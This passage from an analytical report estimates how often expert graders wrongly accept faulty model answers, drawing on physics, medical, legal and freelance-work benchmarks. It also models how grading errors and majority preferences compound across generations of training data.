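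The same thing happened in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found and corrected subtle errors, and in every such case the model's answer was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other problems had left a convention open, so the researchers changed the answer key to accept more than one answer.

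Mistakes in an answer key let few errors into the training data, because a wrong answer gets through only if it matches the key's own mistake. Suppose 10% of a key's answers are wrong, and one in ten of the model's wrong answers to those questions matches the key. Then the check keeps 90% of correct answers (*s* = 0.90) and accepts 1% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.01). The correct answers it rejects are mostly to questions that the expert also found difficult. Chandra and colleagues made accidental matches especially unlikely by asking for long decimal numbers or sequences of whole numbers.

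This fails when the key and the model make the same mistakes, as they did when Zhu and Kang built a key from a model's own errors. The physics experts corrected their solutions after rechecking the ones the model had disagreed with, but a shared mistake produces no disagreement to prompt a recheck. A developer could look for shared mistakes by having a second expert solve a random sample of the questions without seeing either answer.

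## Medicine, law, professional work and matters of preference

Experts have to judge whether a model has advised a patient well or drafted a sound contract, because neither can be checked against an answer key. Most studies of these judgements report how often two experts agree rather than how often they are right. Even if the graders are equally good and their mistakes are conditionally independent, the same agreement rate is consistent with a range of false acceptance rates.

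Suppose two graders disagree on a share *D* of items and each accepts a share *q*. If they make only false rejections, *f* is zero. If they make only false acceptances, they never disagree about a right item, and *f* reaches its highest possible value:

*f* = *D* / [2(1 − *q*)]

Two graders who disagree on 20% of items could therefore have an *f* of up to 0.20 if each rejects half of the items, and up to 0.50 if each rejects a fifth. Mistakes that both graders make would raise *f* further.

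### Physicians who grade medical answers

HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, includes physicians' verdicts on whether a model's answer to a medical question meets a written criterion, such as making an emergency referral or asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had two graders. The physicians found the criterion met 77% of the time, so *f* could be anything from 0 to 0.48.

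Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, compared two groups of physicians in China, one of 90 and one of 45. Both groups graded the same 2,750 answers from 11 models against 30 yes-or-no criteria per answer, which gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The groups agreed about 77% of the time. The published measure is macro-F1, which nearly equals percent agreement here because the physicians found about half of the criteria met. The highest possible *f* is 0.24, half of HealthBench's figure. These physicians disagreed about as often as HealthBench's but rejected twice as large a share of what they read, so the same amount of disagreement allows a lower rate of false acceptances.

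The next table assumes that false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

| Verdicts | Disagreement | *f* | *R*, *a* = 2 | *R*, *a* = 5 | *R*, *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, all cases | 22% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| HealthBench, question lacks information or is unclear | 28% | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| HealthBench, no uncertainty | 13% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
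| ClinConsensus, model with most agreement | 16% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| ClinConsensus, model with least agreement | 29% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 2.18 |

On this assumption, physicians would stop errors from growing if the carry-over factor *a* were 2, and would mostly do so if it were 5. If all the mistakes in HealthBench were false acceptances, *R* would be 0.96 if *a* were 2 and 2.4 if *a* were 5.

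Replacing the worst graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which physician was grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the particular case. When they removed the votes of seven unusually inconsistent or extreme physicians, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, though part of this pattern is automatic, because a case with mostly identical verdicts can't contain much disagreement.

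Writing better questions looks more promising. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question left out information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. In the table, when *a* is 5, these rates correspond to *R* values of about 1 and 0.38. A developer who has a model write the questions could require it to include details such as the patient's age and other medicines. But the two sets of questions may differ in other ways, and these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting the questions might achieve less than the table suggests.

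ClinConsensus also hints that physicians may agree less as answers improve. They agreed least about answers from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the disputed answers were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which medicines to avoid, and physicians might differ on whether to give credit for it. Different physicians sometimes graded different models, so some of the difference between models may come from the graders.

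### Breast biopsies

Agreement between graders can't show how often both are wrong. In diagnosis, researchers can sometimes compare each doctor's diagnosis with a reference diagnosis. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Elmore and colleagues' *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), which found 75.3% agreement with the reference diagnosis overall but only 48% for atypia, where cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

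Suppose a model describes biopsies and a pathologist accepts or rejects each description. If every disagreement in the study were a mistake of the kind the model makes, *f* would be about 0.25 overall and 0.52 for atypia. With *s* at 0.9 and *a* at 2, *R* is 0.55 overall and 1.16 for atypia. These are upper limits, because some of the pathologists' mistakes would have run opposite to the model's and so would not have led them to accept its description. A developer who relied on the overall figure could still miss that errors grow in one category, atypia.

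Agreement varies at least as much in psychiatry. In trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, also cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, kappa ranged from below 0.20 for some of the 23 diagnoses to 0.60–0.79 for others. It was 0.28 for major depression.

### Legal answers

Law combines facts that anyone can look up with arguments on which good lawyers differ. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe a typical task from APEX-Agents, a test of corporate law, banking and consulting. The model must decide whether the data exposed in a breach are personal data under GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. An AI model grades the answers against a list of self-contained facts, so the test doesn't measure how often lawyers agree. The Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, excludes most legal work because of concerns about personal information.

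Without such a measurement, a developer can at least separate errors that a grader can look up from those that are open to argument. A grader can check whether a cited article of the GDPR exists, whether it contains the quoted words, and whether a court decision is still in force. But graders may disagree about whether an exception applies to an unusual set of facts.

Suppose graders who open every citation accept 2% of the false ones, while graders who trust any citation that looks familiar accept half. With *s* at 0.9 and *a* at 5, *R* is 0.11 for the first group and 2.8 for the second, even though the second group might know just as much law. If even the graders who open every citation accept 30% of faulty arguments, *R* for those arguments is 1.7, so bad arguments could multiply even while grading keeps false citations rare.

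### Splitting a judgement into parts

A developer might hope to do better in every field by having graders check an answer in parts. Suppose an answer has *n* parts, graders judge each part separately with the same *s* and *f*, and the answer passes only if every part does. A right answer passes with probability *s*ⁿ. An answer with *k* faulty parts passes with probability *f*ᵏ*s*ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Dividing the second by the first gives the factor by which grading multiplies the odds of such an answer:

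(*f*/*s*)ᵏ

For an answer with one faulty part, this is *f*/*s*, the same as for a grader who judges a single item. With five parts, an *s* of 0.87 and an *f* of 0.13, half of the right answers pass and 7% of those with one fault do, so the odds fall to 15% of what they were. Judging only the faulty part would reduce the odds as much without losing half of the right answers. Splitting therefore helps with single faults only if graders judge a part more accurately than the whole. It helps much more with answers that have several faults. With two faults, the odds fall to about 2% of what they were.

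The clearest evidence that some parts of an answer are easier to grade than others comes from mathematics, where the experts in *IMProofBench* agreed much more often about end results than about faulty logic. If mistakes were equally common in both directions and *a* were 10, *R* would be 0.34 for wrong results and 2.67 for faulty logic. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria that called for a value judgement than about factual ones, but the wording and length of the criterion and the length of the answer together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. These studies don't measure the gain from splitting answers into parts, because they compare one part with another rather than grading the same answers whole and then in parts.

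Requiring an answer to meet every criterion can also set an impossible standard. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write answers to 285 of their cases, and a separate group of physicians found that those answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 of 30. Zheng and colleagues therefore give a model credit only if it meets at least 10 criteria. This is a sensible way to compare models but an unsafe rule for training data, because an answer could meet 20 criteria and still fail the one about a dangerous drug interaction. As the researchers acknowledge, their criteria all count equally, however severe the error. A developer could instead require answers to meet the few criteria where an error would be dangerous, and set a minimum score for the rest.

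### Professional work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. For 220 tasks, experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, although the style may sometimes have given it away. Three experts graded each piece of work. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on average, counting as half an agreement any case where only one of them declared a tie.

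If ties are ignored and mistakes are equally common in both directions, *f* is about 0.18. That gives an *R* of 0.43 when *a* is 2 and 1.08 when *a* is 5, about the same as for the most disputed model in ClinConsensus.

But work that loses a comparison can still be fit for use. Other experts re-examined the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3% of its losing work catastrophic and another 26% bad. They preferred the model's work in about 23% of cases and rated the rest, nearly half, acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A grader who was asked only whether the work was fit for use would have accepted about seven in ten of the losing pieces. A developer who wants to keep errors out of training data should ask graders whether work is fit for use, because choosing the better of two good reports doesn't remove any errors.

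*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs. For each one, three evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good as the professional's. They agreed 94.4% of the time.

This is much less impressive than it looks, because the best model passed on only 2.5% of projects. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree on 95.1% of them. By the formula at the start of this section, *f* is at most about 0.03, but an *f* that low is safe only if the graders also recognise good work. Graders who accept at random have an *s* as low as their *f*, so *R* equals *a*.

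Besides measuring agreement, the researchers re-examined every piece of work that the evaluators had accepted, which should have removed most false acceptances. They also checked 50 random projects for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, and found none. But at a pass rate of 2.5%, 50 projects would contain only one or two acceptable pieces, so this check provides almost no evidence about *s*.

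Models now pass far more often. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a pass rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for its successor. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists Fable 5's score but still gives the original agreement figure of 94.4%. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work got better. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how evaluators are helped to judge work as a paying client would rather than by superficial features.

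Mazeika and colleagues also found evidence against splitting judgements too finely. They first tried detailed lists of criteria for each project, but these were inadequate, especially for design. A logo can have the right size, colours and file format and still be too ugly to sell. They switched to a single overall judgement with a written justification.

### What expert grading costs

In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages, though the researchers think experts this senior would cost more. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes, worth $361. Checking was therefore faster, but it still cost about a quarter as much as doing the task.

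A panel can erase that advantage. Even if the third expert only breaks ties, a majority vote of three takes about 2.3 reviews per item, at a cost of $197. If 39% of the items pass, which was GPT-5's success rate, each accepted item costs about $505, more than paying a professional to write one. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the professional on 74% of tasks, and at that rate an accepted item costs about $266.

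Even the lower figure is prohibitive for a large dataset. If each SafeMed-R1 item took as long to review as a GDPval task, the 622,000 approvals alone would take 1.1 million hours and cost $54 million.

Reviews for the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average, although the projects had taken professionals 28.9 hours. Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, and early models often produced obvious ones, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect reviews to take longer as such flaws disappear. Each review would then cost more while the remaining mistakes became harder to see, although fewer rejected items would partly offset the added cost.

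An automatic judge is the obvious way to save money. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The researchers adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of older models' work, close to the human rate of 3.3%. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. If the human verdicts are correct, at least 65% of the work the judge accepted from GPT-5.5 should have been rejected. Its *f* was at most about 0.03 on the older models and at least 0.12 on GPT-5.5.

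In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the picture of a redesigned bathroom looked good, but an image generator had made it, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. A person who looked only at the picture would have missed it too, so quick human reviews may save less than they seem to.

### Comparing two answers

People agree less when they judge which of two pieces of work is better. When Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators compared two models' work, with the option of calling a tie, they gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They chose opposite sides only 5.9% of the time, so they mostly disagreed about whether either model's work was better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, found that people agreed with one another about 80% of the time on ordinary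 chatbot answers.

If one answer really is better, 80% agreement implies that each person is wrong about 11% of the time, again assuming independent mistakes that are equally common in both directions. That error rate would be low enough to stop errors from growing when *a* is 5. But the calculation doesn't apply if two people disagree because they want different things.

### Noise or difference?

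Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021) that disagreement between professionals is largely error. A patient's diagnosis shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty or whether the doctor is tired. If two doctors give different answers to the same question about the same patient, at least one of them is wrong.

There is good evidence for this view in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time, and their values are unlikely to have changed between readings. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about as often when the medical evidence was uncertain (13.4%) as when it was clear (13.2%). If the disagreement came from different schools of thought, it should have been more common on the uncertain questions.

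The opposing view is that people can disagree without anyone being wrong. Patients differ over whether they want a blunt or a gentle answer, and editors differ over whether short sentences read well or sound choppy. In such cases, a single "correct" label records only which side had more graders. The HealthBench paper lists risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons why physicians disagreed. James cites Deng and colleagues (2023), who found that models can learn better from labels when they take into account who gave them. If graders disagreed only through carelessness, knowing who gave each label would help only to identify the careless graders.

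Physician identity had a small effect in HealthBench, which shows that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. A physician could still have stable views that differ by topic, such as being cautious about pregnancy and relaxed about back pain. Separating stable views from passing moods would require giving the same physicians the same cases twice, which HealthBench did not do.

Both views are probably right about different parts of the same answer. Whether a dose is correct doesn't depend on what the patient prefers, and the evidence from repeated readings suggests that much expert disagreement about such facts is noise. For tone, style and acceptable risk, there may be no right answer, in which case *f* is undefined, although one group's taste can still compound.

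### Drift towards the larger group

Suppose a model writes in two equally common styles, and 60% of graders prefer the first. Every grader accepts 80% of items in the style they prefer and 40% of items in the other. On average, graders then accept 64% of items in the first style and 56% in the second. If each new model reproduces the proportions in its training data, the first style spreads as follows.

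| Rule | Odds of the first style, per generation | Share after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | × 1.14 | 79% |
| Majority of three | × 1.19 | 86% |
| All three accept | × 1.49 | 98% |

A strict panel removes errors best when graders' mistakes are independent, but it also eliminates the minority's preferred style fastest, even though no grader has made a mistake. A developer who measured only agreement might be pleased, because graders disagree less as that style disappears.

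Giving each group a fixed part of the training set prevents this. If the larger group chooses 60% of every set and the smaller group 40%, the first style settles at 80% instead of taking over. If each group chooses half, the styles stay equally common. The developer has to know which groups exist and decide how much each should count, and can't work that out from any measure of grader accuracy. The developer can also use the two methods in sequence, with a strict panel removing the factual errors before each group chooses from what is left.
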